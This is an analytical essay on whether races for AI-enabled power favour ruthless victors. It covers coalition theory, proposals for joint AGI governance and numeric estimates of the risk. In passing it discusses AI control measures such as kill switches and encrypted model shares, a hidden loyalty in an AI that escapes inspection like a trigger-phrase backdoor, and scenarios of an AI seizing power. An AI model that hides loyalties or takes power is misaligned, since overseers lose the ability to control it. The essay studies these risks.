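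A project that other countries accept as legitimate also meets less resistance. Governments that expect a share of the benefits have less reason to steal its models, sabotage it or race against it. Mergers leave fewer teams and less enmity, which usually lowers the risk of disaster in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

Wars give some evidence that broad support helps a side win. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, in *Democracies at War* (2002), found that democracies had won more than three-quarters of their wars since 1815. They argue that this is because elected leaders avoid wars they expect to lose and soldiers fight better for a government they support. Michael Desch replied that democracies were often richer and stronger to begin with.

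Allies are also unreliable. *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts* (Bloch, 2010) reports an early estimate that states honour their alliances 27 per cent of the time, and a later estimate of about 75 per cent, which took account of exactly what each treaty required. Even at the higher rate, eight partners deciding independently would all keep their word only 10 per cent of the time.

### Reverse dominance

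Hendrycks modelled his AI Leviathan on an idea Boehm developed in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993). Boehm began with a puzzle, which the P2P Foundation quotes in its entry of the same title. African great apes, chiefdoms, kingdoms and states all have strong hierarchies, yet many small human societies do not. Other anthropologists had mostly explained this by ecological or social conditions, but Boehm found egalitarian behaviour in such varied settings that he thought people must create it on purpose. Followers dominate their leaders, guided by a shared dislike of bossiness. They mock or ignore a man who gives orders, move away from him, and in extreme cases kill him.

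Where this works, selection runs against ruthless behaviour inside the group. If a tenth of leaders behave ruthlessly and are 80 per cent as likely as the others to survive each round, their share falls to about 1 per cent after ten rounds. But followers can punish only what they see, so an ambitious man who shares his meat and waits may never be punished. Boehm thought the wish to dominate persisted. P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation* quotes his remark that any such arrangement contains "potentially explosive political tension".

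Scale is the other difficulty. *The Inverted Pyramid* (2011) quotes Boehm's claim that egalitarian politics is highly predictable in small, self-governing groups. Members of a small band know one another and can usually walk away from a bully, but citizens of a world state could do neither. A council of a dozen governments is closer to a band in size, and its members could watch one another, but only through layers of secrecy that no band has.

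### Bostrom's war between alliances

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom describes another way gentler contenders, his eudaemonic agents, might survive a general war for resources. When two species compete for one niche, the less efficient usually disappears, but intelligent agents can form alliances, and there is no reason to expect all the eudaemonic ones to be on the same side.

Human allies can desert one another, but Bostrom suggests that more advanced minds might be able to prove they had permanently committed to an alliance, perhaps through mind-scanning and technologies for controlling motivation. When war broke out, rival coalitions would bid for uncommitted agents, and some eudaemonic agents would strike good deals with the coalition that went on to win. Its members could not change allegiance after victory, so these agents might be safe forever.

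Suppose one coalition has 45 per cent of all resources, another has 35, and unaffiliated eudaemonic agents have 20. Whichever side they join gets a majority, so they can demand protection even though they are the weakest of the three. If they join the larger side and it wins, it no longer needs them and could use its 45 per cent to crush their 20, unless it is bound by a permanent commitment to protect them.

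On this account, values survive because their holders were useful to the winning side at the right moment, whether or not they were good at fighting. The victor would hold a mixture of values, and premise 3 would be partly false. But Bostrom calls the war a costly and risky detour, and he assumes nobody uses a weapon that kills everyone. The winning alliance would be a kind of singleton, so he thinks it would be better to create one directly.

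The commitment must also bind the strong members. A weak member that let its allies control its motivation, while they kept control of their own, would become their servant. And if everyone is bound permanently, nobody can leave when the alliance starts to behave badly.

### How large a winning coalition needs to be

William Riker, in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), argued that winning coalitions tend to be only just large enough to win. He assumed that the winners' gains come entirely from the losers and that everyone knows how strong each side is. Under these assumptions, an unnecessary member takes a share of the gains without helping the coalition win. In the example above, the 35 and the 20 would ally, because their 55 per cent is the smallest possible majority.

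Bloch describes a model by Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook of which countries survive when any group holding more than half of all resources can seize the rest. Every country is safe only if each is *essential*, meaning that it belongs to at least one winning coalition that would lose without it. A country with 3 per cent of the world's resources, for example, is essential only if some group of other countries holds more than 47 per cent but no more than 50 per cent.

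- If the others hold 48, 27 and 22 per cent, it is essential, because it can turn 48 into 51.
- If the others hold 45, 30 and 22 per cent, any two of them win without it, and they can eliminate it.

The small country's conduct and values are the same in both cases.

Other models point towards a coalition of everyone. Bloch reports that contenders who are free to form any group often all join together, because nobody then wastes resources on fighting. Economists have to explain why universal peace is not the usual result. The disagreement with Riker seems to come from his assumption that the prize is fixed. AI might create so much wealth that the winners would gain little by leaving people out. Control is harder to expand, since every vote given to a newcomer dilutes the others. A coalition might therefore share its wealth widely while sharing little of its power.

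### Fighting over the prize

Skaperdas (1998), in *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, found that two of three contenders will ally against the third only if joining forces brings increasing returns, making them more than twice as effective together as one alone. Suppose three equal contenders each have a one-in-three chance, and two of them ally but must later fight each other for the prize. If doubling their strength doubles their odds, they win two times in three and each then wins the later fight half the time, so each still has a one-in-three chance of the prize. If doubling their strength quadruples their odds, they win four times in five and each has a 40 per cent chance.

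Skaperdas also found that the weaker contenders tend to ally against the strongest. To show why, the table gives each contender's chance of ending up with the prize in an invented example where their strengths are 3, 2 and 2 and odds rise with the square of strength.

| Alliance | Strongest | Weaker A | Weaker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 24% | 24% |
| A and B | 36% | 32% | 32% |
| Strongest and A | 60% | 27% | 14% |

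In a contest between a leader and two weaker rivals, A and B, the leader would like an ally, but A does better by joining B. A leader who got ahead by cutting corners might therefore lose to the rivals it frightened. Pooling chips could well bring increasing returns in AI, because a joint project can train a larger model than any member could alone. But A and B need not be any kinder than the leader, and they would still have to fight each other after beating it.

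In *Brothers in arms*, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) calculated how that last fight affects an alliance. In their model, two allies face a lone rival, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Allies who will split the prize equally win a third of the time, because each leaves some of the work to the other. Allies who will have to fight over the prize win only a fifth of the time, and each expects a gain of 3 per cent of the prize after subtracting the effort spent. In a three-way contest without alliances, each contestant would expect 11 per cent.

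Ke and colleagues tested this with 240 students in Munich. In an early version of the paper, allies put in about as much effort as the lone player whether or not they expected to fight each other later, and former allies fought about as hard as strangers did. In the abstract of the published version, they report that the expected quarrel weakened the alliance and that former allies fought harder than strangers. According to the Max Planck Society's *Once the conflict is over* (2012), allies together made only half the lone player's effort even when they were sure to share the prize. The effect of an expected quarrel on effort therefore looks fragile. But winning together did not make people gentler with one another in either version, and the researchers advise allies to agree on how to divide the prize before the conflict.

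### Whom a ruler needs after winning

The most hopeful theory about broad coalitions assumes that rulers mainly want to stay in power, and it doesn't require them to be kind. It comes from *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (not the co-author of the race model), Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow. In the theory, the *selectorate* is everyone with a say in choosing the ruler, and the *winning coalition* is the part of it whose support the ruler needs.

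A ruler who depends on 100 people and has $1 billion to spend can give each of them $10 million. One who depends on 10 million people can give each only $100, and will please them more by spending the money on courts, roads and schools. These are public goods, so people outside the winning coalition benefit too.

Supporters are also more loyal when they are easy to replace. If a ruler needs 100 people out of a selectorate of 10,000, a supporter who helps overthrow him has about a 1 per cent chance of a place in the next ruler's coalition. If the ruler needs 5,000, the chance is about 50 per cent, so he must work harder to keep their support.

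A contender that needed many partners to win might therefore govern tolerably even with ruthless values, but only while it still needed those partners. Robot police and soldiers would reduce the number of people a ruler depends on, and a project that had relied on foreign chips might learn to make its own. The theory also gives little reassurance to people abroad. It predicts that rulers with large winning coalitions will fight harder in wars, because they can't buy enough loyalty to stay in power after a defeat.

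### Kind to insiders, hostile to outsiders

Konrad's *Strategic aspects of fighting in alliances* lists in-group favouritism, a preference for one's own side, among the things that shape how allies behave. Choi and Bowles's *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007) tries to explain how it might have evolved. Altruism here means helping one's own group even though it leaves oneself worse off. Parochialism means hostility to other groups, which also leaves people worse off because they lose exchange and help in bad years. Selfish and tolerant people should do better, so both traits should die out.

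Their simulation has 20 groups with 26 members in each generation, sizes meant to resemble those of early human societies. Each person is either altruistic or not, and either parochial or not, and children inherit these traits from their parents. Altruists give up 0.01 to add 0.02 to a pool shared by the whole group, so non-altruists do better than altruists in the same group.

Each generation, every group meets another. A peaceful meeting benefits the tolerant members of both. The more parochial members there are, the likelier the meeting is to be hostile. Only people who are both parochial and altruistic will fight, and a hostile meeting is more likely to lead to war when the groups' shares of fighters differ more. If fighters make up 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other, the chance of war is 20 per cent. In a war, 14 per cent of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger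 group wins, half of the losing group's remaining members die as well, and the winners' children take their places.

The simulated population spends most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4 per cent of people are parochial altruists and 24 per cent of meetings are hostile. In the warlike state, two-thirds are parochial altruists, three-quarters of meetings are hostile, and war kills 3.6 per cent of the population in each generation. That death rate is less than a third of one estimate for real early societies. Neither parochialism nor altruism would have lasted without the other. The population can move between the two states in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

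Choi and Bowles don't claim that genes for these traits exist, and they say teaching can redirect or override human parochialism. Larger groups and more migration also made the traits rarer. Still, a group can win because its members are generous to one another and merciless to everyone else, so how they treat one another is little evidence of how they will treat outsiders.

A worldwide coalition would have no foreign enemies, and in this model selection favours hostility only because groups fight. But altruism also depends on war. Without war, selection favours tolerant people who contribute nothing. Genes change far too slowly to matter here, though habits and institutions might shift in the same direction within a few decades.

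Leaders who wanted to keep such a coalition united might also look for new outsiders. Governments that had refused to join would be the obvious choice, followed by unpopular minorities at home. Animals and future generations can't join an alliance or threaten to leave one. AI systems could be in the same position if they turned out to have interests.

### The settlement of 1945

The alliance that won the Second World War broke up within a few years of victory. Its members had expected trouble. In January 1941, before the United States entered the war, American officers preparing for talks with Britain received a warning that Ke and colleagues quote: "Never absent from British minds are their postwar interests, commercial and military." By 1949 the Soviet Union had blockaded West Berlin, and the Western powers had formed NATO against their former ally.

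The victors also created institutions that partly constrained them. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry compares the settlements after 1815, 1919 and 1945. A state that has just won a great war can dominate the others, abandon them, or build an order they accept. To build such an order, it gives up some of its immediate advantage and ties itself to shared institutions. In return, weaker states accept an order that will still serve the winner after its lead has shrunk. Ikenberry thinks democracies can make this bargain more credibly, because other countries can see how they reach decisions and lobby them.

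The best modern example of a strong winner choosing restraint is the United States, which produced about half of the world's industrial output in 1945 yet bound itself to its allies and helped rebuild Germany and Japan. In Ikenberry's account, a winner restrains itself mainly because it expects its lead to shrink, but a victor with a decisive strategic advantage would not expect this. The United States also had a powerful rival, though Ikenberry points out that the Western institutions outlived the Soviet Union.

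The atomic bomb project is a closer parallel to a joint AI project. In 1943 Britain merged its bomb research into the American effort. The Quebec Agreement barred each country from using the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill privately agreed to continue full collaboration after the war. Roosevelt died in 1945, and in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which ended nearly all sharing of nuclear secrets. Most members of Congress had never heard of the Quebec Agreement. Britain decided in 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952.

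Britain lost its share without any plot to exclude it, because the people who had promised it were gone, the promise was secret, and the United States no longer needed British help. Britain could recover only because it still had scientists who knew how to build a bomb.

### Shared ownership of AI companies

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that people around the world hold shares in them. Companies would strengthen their corporate governance, and a government would set the rules for responsible development. Bostrom also calls for measures to make expropriation less likely, and for international agreements where useful and feasible. In a preamble, he describes the model as basically the status quo, though current practice is an imperfect version of it, and says he does not hold it with great conviction.

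Bostrom compares his open global investment model with proposals to copy the Manhattan Project, the European physics laboratory CERN or the satellite organisation Intelsat. He thinks his model has advantages in inclusiveness, incentives and practicality, especially if AGI is near. According to *open global investment comparisons and critique*, he considers it robust because it relies on property rights, which have a long record, rather than on newly designed institutions.

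Foreign shareholders would gain from the company's success, so they might mind less if it won. Lower enmity would make the race less dangerous. But people with nothing to invest would be left out unless their governments bought shares for them, and many small shareholders would have little control over directors or over the government that wrote the rules.

Shareholders' protection against an inner group would be mostly legal. Property rights work well while courts can enforce them, but victors have cancelled them before. In 1918 the Bolshevik government repudiated Russia's foreign debts, and the bondholders had no way to make it pay. A company or state with a decisive strategic advantage could cancel its shareholders' claims in the same way.

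### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought proposes an organisation of governments instead, modelled on Intelsat, which began with an agreement among a small group of countries that others later joined. The founders of the AGI project would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the four chip-making countries. Others, including China, could buy in later. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work.

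Countries that stayed out but stopped frontier training would get cheap access to AI, some equity, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, while those that kept training would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill admits that the list of founders is unjust to most of the world's population, but he thinks it may be the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything.

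The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, the other founders together 15 per cent and countries in good standing together 10 per cent, with 23 per cent for sale. Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI, which countries are in good standing and how to amend the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

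These numbers protect the smaller members less than they appear to. The founders together hold 67 per cent, just enough to pass a major decision without anyone else. Companies may buy equity but get no votes. If they bought all 23 per cent on sale, and only equity with votes counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, slightly over two-thirds. The founders' condition would then be the only check on the United States, and the draft treaty at the end of the note omits that condition.

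MacAskill also argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely than a single democracy to become authoritarian. Each member fears the others and will demand checks, and few leaders of democracies want to be dictators. If 10 per cent did, and nine leaders had equal votes, the chance that most of them were would-be dictators would be about 0.1 per cent. But if one leader had 52 per cent of the votes, that leader would decide all ordinary matters, and the chance that a would-be dictator decided them would be 10 per cent.

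The proposal therefore adds physical safeguards. Half of the computing would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and unlocking the model would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Encryption protects a stored model better than one already running in a data centre that the host country's troops could occupy.

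The treaty's timing may be its weakest point. It would be provisional, and members would negotiate a permanent one within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. MacAskill wants to avoid locking in major decisions early, which is sensible if the founders are likely to have made mistakes. But the smaller founders' best bargaining tool is their place in the chip supply chain, and AGI might let the United States do without them. They could then have as little leverage as Britain had in 1946.

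One safeguard in the draft might last longer. The rules for the AI's conduct should prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person. This resembles Bostrom's permanent commitment, except that it binds the AI instead of the allies, and it could keep protecting members who no longer had anything to offer. Members would have to be able to verify that the AI has no such loyalty, but a hidden one could escape inspection, like the misbehaviour in the insecure-code experiment that appeared only with a trigger phrase.

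## Assessing three routes to a singleton, with numbers

Whether the objection from the race holds for a given route to a singleton depends on how much ruthlessness helps in one contest, how many contests there are, and how long a victor's values last. Four numbers are enough for a rough estimate that combines these factors.

1. Estimate p, the share of contenders that have ruthless values when the contest starts.
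2. Estimate w, how many times as often those contenders come through a round of selection as the others do.
3. Count k, the number of rounds before somebody gains a decisive strategic advantage. Multiply the odds p : (1 − p) by w once for each round and turn the result back into a share. This is the chance that the victor has ruthless values.
4. Multiply that chance by q, the chance that the values persist after victory.

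As a formula, the chance that the singleton makes ruthless values permanent is

q · p·wᵏ / (p·wᵏ + 1 − p).

The inputs correspond to the premises of the objection. If nobody wins power through a race, k is 0. If competition doesn't favour ruthless values, w is 1 or less. If the winner is certain to give up those values, q is 0.

The formula assumes that the route leads to a singleton. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that even a power with superintelligence may never get far enough ahead to form one. The overall risk from a route is therefore the formula's result multiplied by the chance that the route produces a singleton.

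### Three routes

Every input in the table is illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a race to world power. In all three routes, 10 per cent of contenders are ruthless at the start. The last column shows the result if values had no effect on who wins.

| Route | w | k | Victor is ruthless | q | Ruthless values become permanent | Same, with w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with a sudden lead | 2 | 1 | 18% | 0.8 | 15% | 8% |
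| Two states in a long contest | 1.5 | 5 | 46% | 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| Coalition that rewards trustworthiness | 0.8 | 3 | 5% | 0.5 | 3% | 5% |

The company gets only one round because its rivals have no time to respond. Its q is high because a few people would control the result and could secure it quickly. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* points out that a company with a temporary lead could claim unowned resources in the solar system, with perhaps a billion times the energy Earth gets from sunlight, and then outgrow everyone without fighting.

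This estimate assumes that the lead lasts. A 2026 forum post, *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, argues that there is no credible reason to expect other laboratories to stay far behind Anthropic's Mythos model, because new AI capabilities have always spread quickly. If the company's lead collapsed and two more rounds followed, the estimate would rise from 15 to 38 per cent.

Two states can fight only one deciding round against each other. The other four rounds would have to take place among smaller powers that drop out or join a bloc, or inside the two governments, when a crisis brings down cautious leaders. A w of 1.5 is also quite a strong advantage. If contenders meet in pairs and a tenth of them are ruthless, it requires the ruthless ones to win about 74 per cent of their meetings with the others. Using the w of 1.14 from the earlier race between a hostile team and a milder one lowers the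 states' result from 27 to 11 per cent.

The coalition's w is below 1 because partners avoid contenders they don't trust. If ruthless members hide their character well enough to raise w to 1.2, the result is 8 per cent.

### Which inputs move the answer most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Company | Two states | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
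| Starting share of 5% or 20% | 8% or 27% | 17% or 39% | 1% or 6% |
| w lower or higher by 0.3 | 13% or 16% | 13% or 41% | 1% or 6% |
| One round fewer or more | 8% or 25% | 22% or 34% | 3% or 2% |
| q lower or higher by 0.2 | 11% or 18% | 18% or 37% | 2% or 4% |

For the company, the starting share matters most, closely followed by the number of rounds. The exact size of w hardly matters because it applies only once. For the two states, w matters most because it compounds over five rounds. The coalition's result depends mainly on w and the starting share, but it stays low throughout.

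Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that ruthless values give no advantage between states (w = 1) or double the chance of surviving each round (w = 2). The result is 6 per cent in the first case and 47 per cent in the second. The average is 26 per cent, almost the same as in the table, but no one who knew w would accept that figure. For a long contest, finding out whether w is above 1 is therefore more useful than refining the other inputs.

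### Evidence on the starting share and on w

*What is malevolence?* collects figures relevant to the starting share. A meta-analysis of 16 samples totalling 11,497 adults put the rate of psychopathy at 4.5 per cent in the general population. The rate was 1.2 per cent on a stricter checklist that gives weight to criminal behaviour, and 12.9 per cent among managers, executives and some other professionals. Starting shares of 4.5, 1.2 and 12.9 per cent give about 7, 2 and 18 per cent for the company route.

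None of these figures measures ruthlessness as the term is used here. Many people who are not psychopaths would harm others to win, so the share of ruthless people could be higher than any of these figures. In a survey of more than 37,000 people, for example, 14.5 per cent strongly agreed that it is wise to keep track of information to use against others later. Dark traits also vary by degree, so any count of ruthless contenders depends on the chosen cutoff.

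The best evidence on w comes from careers and is mixed. In *People with disagreeable personalities* (2020), Cameron Anderson and colleagues measured how selfish, combative and manipulative people were before they started work, then how much power they held about 14 years later. Such people had no advantage in either of the two studies. Anderson told Carrier Management (2020) that this held even in "dog-eat-dog" organisations. According to SciTechDaily, the researchers concluded that aggressive people gained from behaving dominantly but lost as much by neglecting others. A career includes several promotions, so the result suggests that w is close to 1 even over several rounds.

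Other studies suggest that w is above 1. *Cheating at the Top* (Kim and Guinote, 2021) reports five studies with 1,366 people in total, which found that dominant people were overrepresented in powerful positions and were also more dishonest. *Narcissism and Leadership*, a meta-analysis, reports that narcissists are more likely to emerge as leaders but are no more effective as leaders. Extraversion explains their advantage, so groups may be choosing outgoing people and getting some narcissists with them. The procedure should still count this as a w above 1, because the advantage changes who wins, whatever its cause.

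These findings can be reconciled. If dominance helps and neglecting others hurts, a dominant person who also looks after allies could get the benefit without the harm. Such people would not show up in Anderson's average, and a coalition would find them the hardest to screen out. Landay and Harms, who studied psychopathy and leadership, write for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that the average chief executive is unlikely to be a psychopath. But they think leader selection fails to screen out psychopathic tendencies, at least in men.

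All of this concerns individuals inside organisations, and w could be quite different for companies or states. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that a business willing to steal trade secrets or deceive regulators has an advantage where the gains are large and detection is difficult. It also says that the values of AI company employees who care about safety "do not stand a chance" against competitive pressure. The first claim supports a w above 1, but the second points the other way, because if pressure overrides everyone's values, those values can't affect who wins.

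### When values make no difference to winning

If every contender cuts the same corners, as in converged behaviour, w is 1. The chance that the victor has ruthless values then stays at 10 per cent, whether the race has one round or fifty.

The objection holds only where values, or traits that go with them, affect winning. Otherwise, a lottery among the contenders would be just as risky as the race. The difference between the last two columns of the first table shows the effect of selection. It adds about 7 percentage points of risk on the company route and 21 on the states' route, and removes about 2 on the coalition route.

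An 8 per cent chance of permanent ruthless rule would still be alarming, but the remedy depends on w. If w is well above 1, it helps to change the rules of the contest, for instance by punishing theft and broken promises. If w is 1, changing the rules won't alter the victor's values, so it makes more sense to keep ruthless people out of the leading positions beforehand or to limit what any victor can make permanent.

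The formula also leaves out the chance that power turns a decent victor into a ruthless one. If that happened 5 per cent of the time, the coalition's total risk would rise from 3 to about 7 per cent, and most of it would come from holding power.

### Competition without a last round

Selection continues without a singleton, so these results are not in themselves a case against having one. If w stays at 1.5, the ruthless share of the field rises from 10 per cent to 46 per cent after five rounds, 86 per cent after ten and over 99 per cent after twenty. Even a w of 1.05 raises it to 56 per cent after fifty rounds and 94 per cent after a hundred. A singleton stops this process, permanently if nothing inside it restarts the competition.

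Assadi gives the spread of farming as a historical example of competition producing a result that almost nobody would have chosen. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they usually won fights over territory. He adds that competition can change what people value, so anyone who later stops it and chooses a future will choose according to those changed values. David Duvenaud, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, expects a similar problem even if AI systems faithfully follow the people they serve, since civilisation as a whole could still drift towards "growth for growth's sake".

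Competition without a singleton need not go on forever, though. Assadi calculates a lower bound on the chance of a future shaped by competition by multiplying the chances of no world government, no strong coordination among many powers and no strong advantage for defenders. Suppose there is no world government, and strong coordination and a strong defensive advantage each have a 40 per cent chance of appearing. The chance of neither is then 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. In the other 64 per cent of cases, ruthless contenders might keep what they have but be unable to take over the rest.

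The value of w can also change. Assadi points out that technology has recently changed so fast that selection has had little time to favour the institutions best suited to any one stage. If w alternates between 1.5 and 0.6, the odds of ruthlessness fall by a tenth every two rounds, so unending competition slowly makes the field less ruthless.

The coalition route has the lowest risk because it rewards trustworthiness. But if the wider world rewarded trustworthiness too, competition alone would reduce ruthlessness, and there would be less need for a singleton. Three more rounds at w = 0.8, for example, would cut the ruthless share from about 5 to 3 per cent. The case for a coalition is strongest if trustworthiness is an advantage while allies are gathering but would not be in the competition that followed if no coalition formed.

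A singleton also removes the chance of correction. Suppose that, in a world of rivals, ruthless powers have a 10 per cent chance each century of gaining dominance if they lack it and a 20 per cent chance of losing it if they have it. In the long run they dominate 10/(10 + 20), or a third, of the time. On the states' route, a singleton has a 27 per cent chance of being ruthless forever. The averages are close, but only the world of rivals keeps recovering from ruthless rule. Someone who thinks permanent ruin is much worse than occasional bad centuries should prefer the world of rivals.

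A singleton looks much better if ruthless powers become better at staying on top. If their chance of losing dominance in a century falls from 20 to 2 per cent, they dominate 83 per cent of the time. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, gives a reason to expect even less chance of recovery under a totalitarian world state, because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Robin Hanson, whom Assadi also cites, expects a world government without competitors to decay like an ageing organism. Such decay might end a ruthless regime, but it could ruin a good one just as easily.

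### Common errors

One error is to infer a contender's values from its behaviour. Suppose that ruthless contenders cut corners 95 per cent of the time in a race and others do so 80 per cent of the time. If 10 per cent of contenders are ruthless, seeing one cut corners raises the chance that it is ruthless only to about 12 per cent. Anyone who treats every corner-cutter as ruthless will greatly overestimate p.

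People also count years when they should count rounds. If two states face each other for ten years and neither loses ground, replaces its leaders or drops out, k is 0 and the ruthless share is still 10 per cent. Counting each year as a round at w = 1.5 would give 86 per cent. For AI systems, which might go through many rounds in a month, the same mistake would underestimate the ruthless share.

Contenders in the final phase have usually been through earlier contests, so a starting share taken from the general population can be too low. The odds of psychopathy among the managers and other professionals in *What is malevolence?* are about three times those in the general population. Five earlier rounds at w = 1.26 would produce a gap of that size, although the samples differ in other ways too.

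Treating q as independent of w is also a mistake, because the traits that help a contender win may be the ones it is least willing to give up. *David Althaus's Shortform* argues that malevolence and ideological fanaticism may both resist a long reflection. Althaus thinks it plausible that some fanatics with powerful AI would try to change reality to fit their beliefs instead of giving them up. However, Davidson's note for Forethought suggests that many bad people do harm mainly as a means to an end, and might behave better once their power was secure.

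Suppose that half of the ruthless contenders in the states' contest love control and the other half use harm only as a means. Those who love control have w = 1.8 and q = 0.9, and the others have w = 1.2 and q = 0.3, so the averages are still 1.5 and 0.6. The chance that ruthless values become permanent rises from 27 per cent in the first table to 45 per cent. About 5 points of the increase come from the difference in w alone, because the stronger type takes over. The other 12 or 13 come from the link between winning and persisting. If the type more likely to win were instead more likely to reform, the chance would be 20 per cent.

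Finally, the winner may not be the contender whose values one has estimated. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* identifies leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as most likely to seize power with AI's help. On the company and state routes, p should therefore describe these people rather than their employees or fellow citizens. A coup inside the winning organisation would also add a round of selection.

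The AI system itself could also be the victor, and that case would need its own inputs. Davidson treats an AI seizing power as only moderate evidence that its goals were bad. He is more worried about systems trained mostly on automated tasks, which might care about finishing work efficiently and fill the future with things of almost no value to people. Such an AI would be hard to count as either ruthless or decent. Davidson leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover, while a commenter on LessWrong's copy of the Forethought note recalls that earlier discussions there had reached the opposite conclusion.

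If the company with a sudden lead had a 30 per cent chance of losing control to its AI, and such an AI had a 50 per cent chance of keeping ruthless or worthless aims forever, the total risk would be 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 50, or about 25 per cent. The 15 in the first term is the percentage risk if the company's leaders kept control. The AI would account for 15 points of the total, so an estimate based only on the leaders' characters would miss most of the risk.
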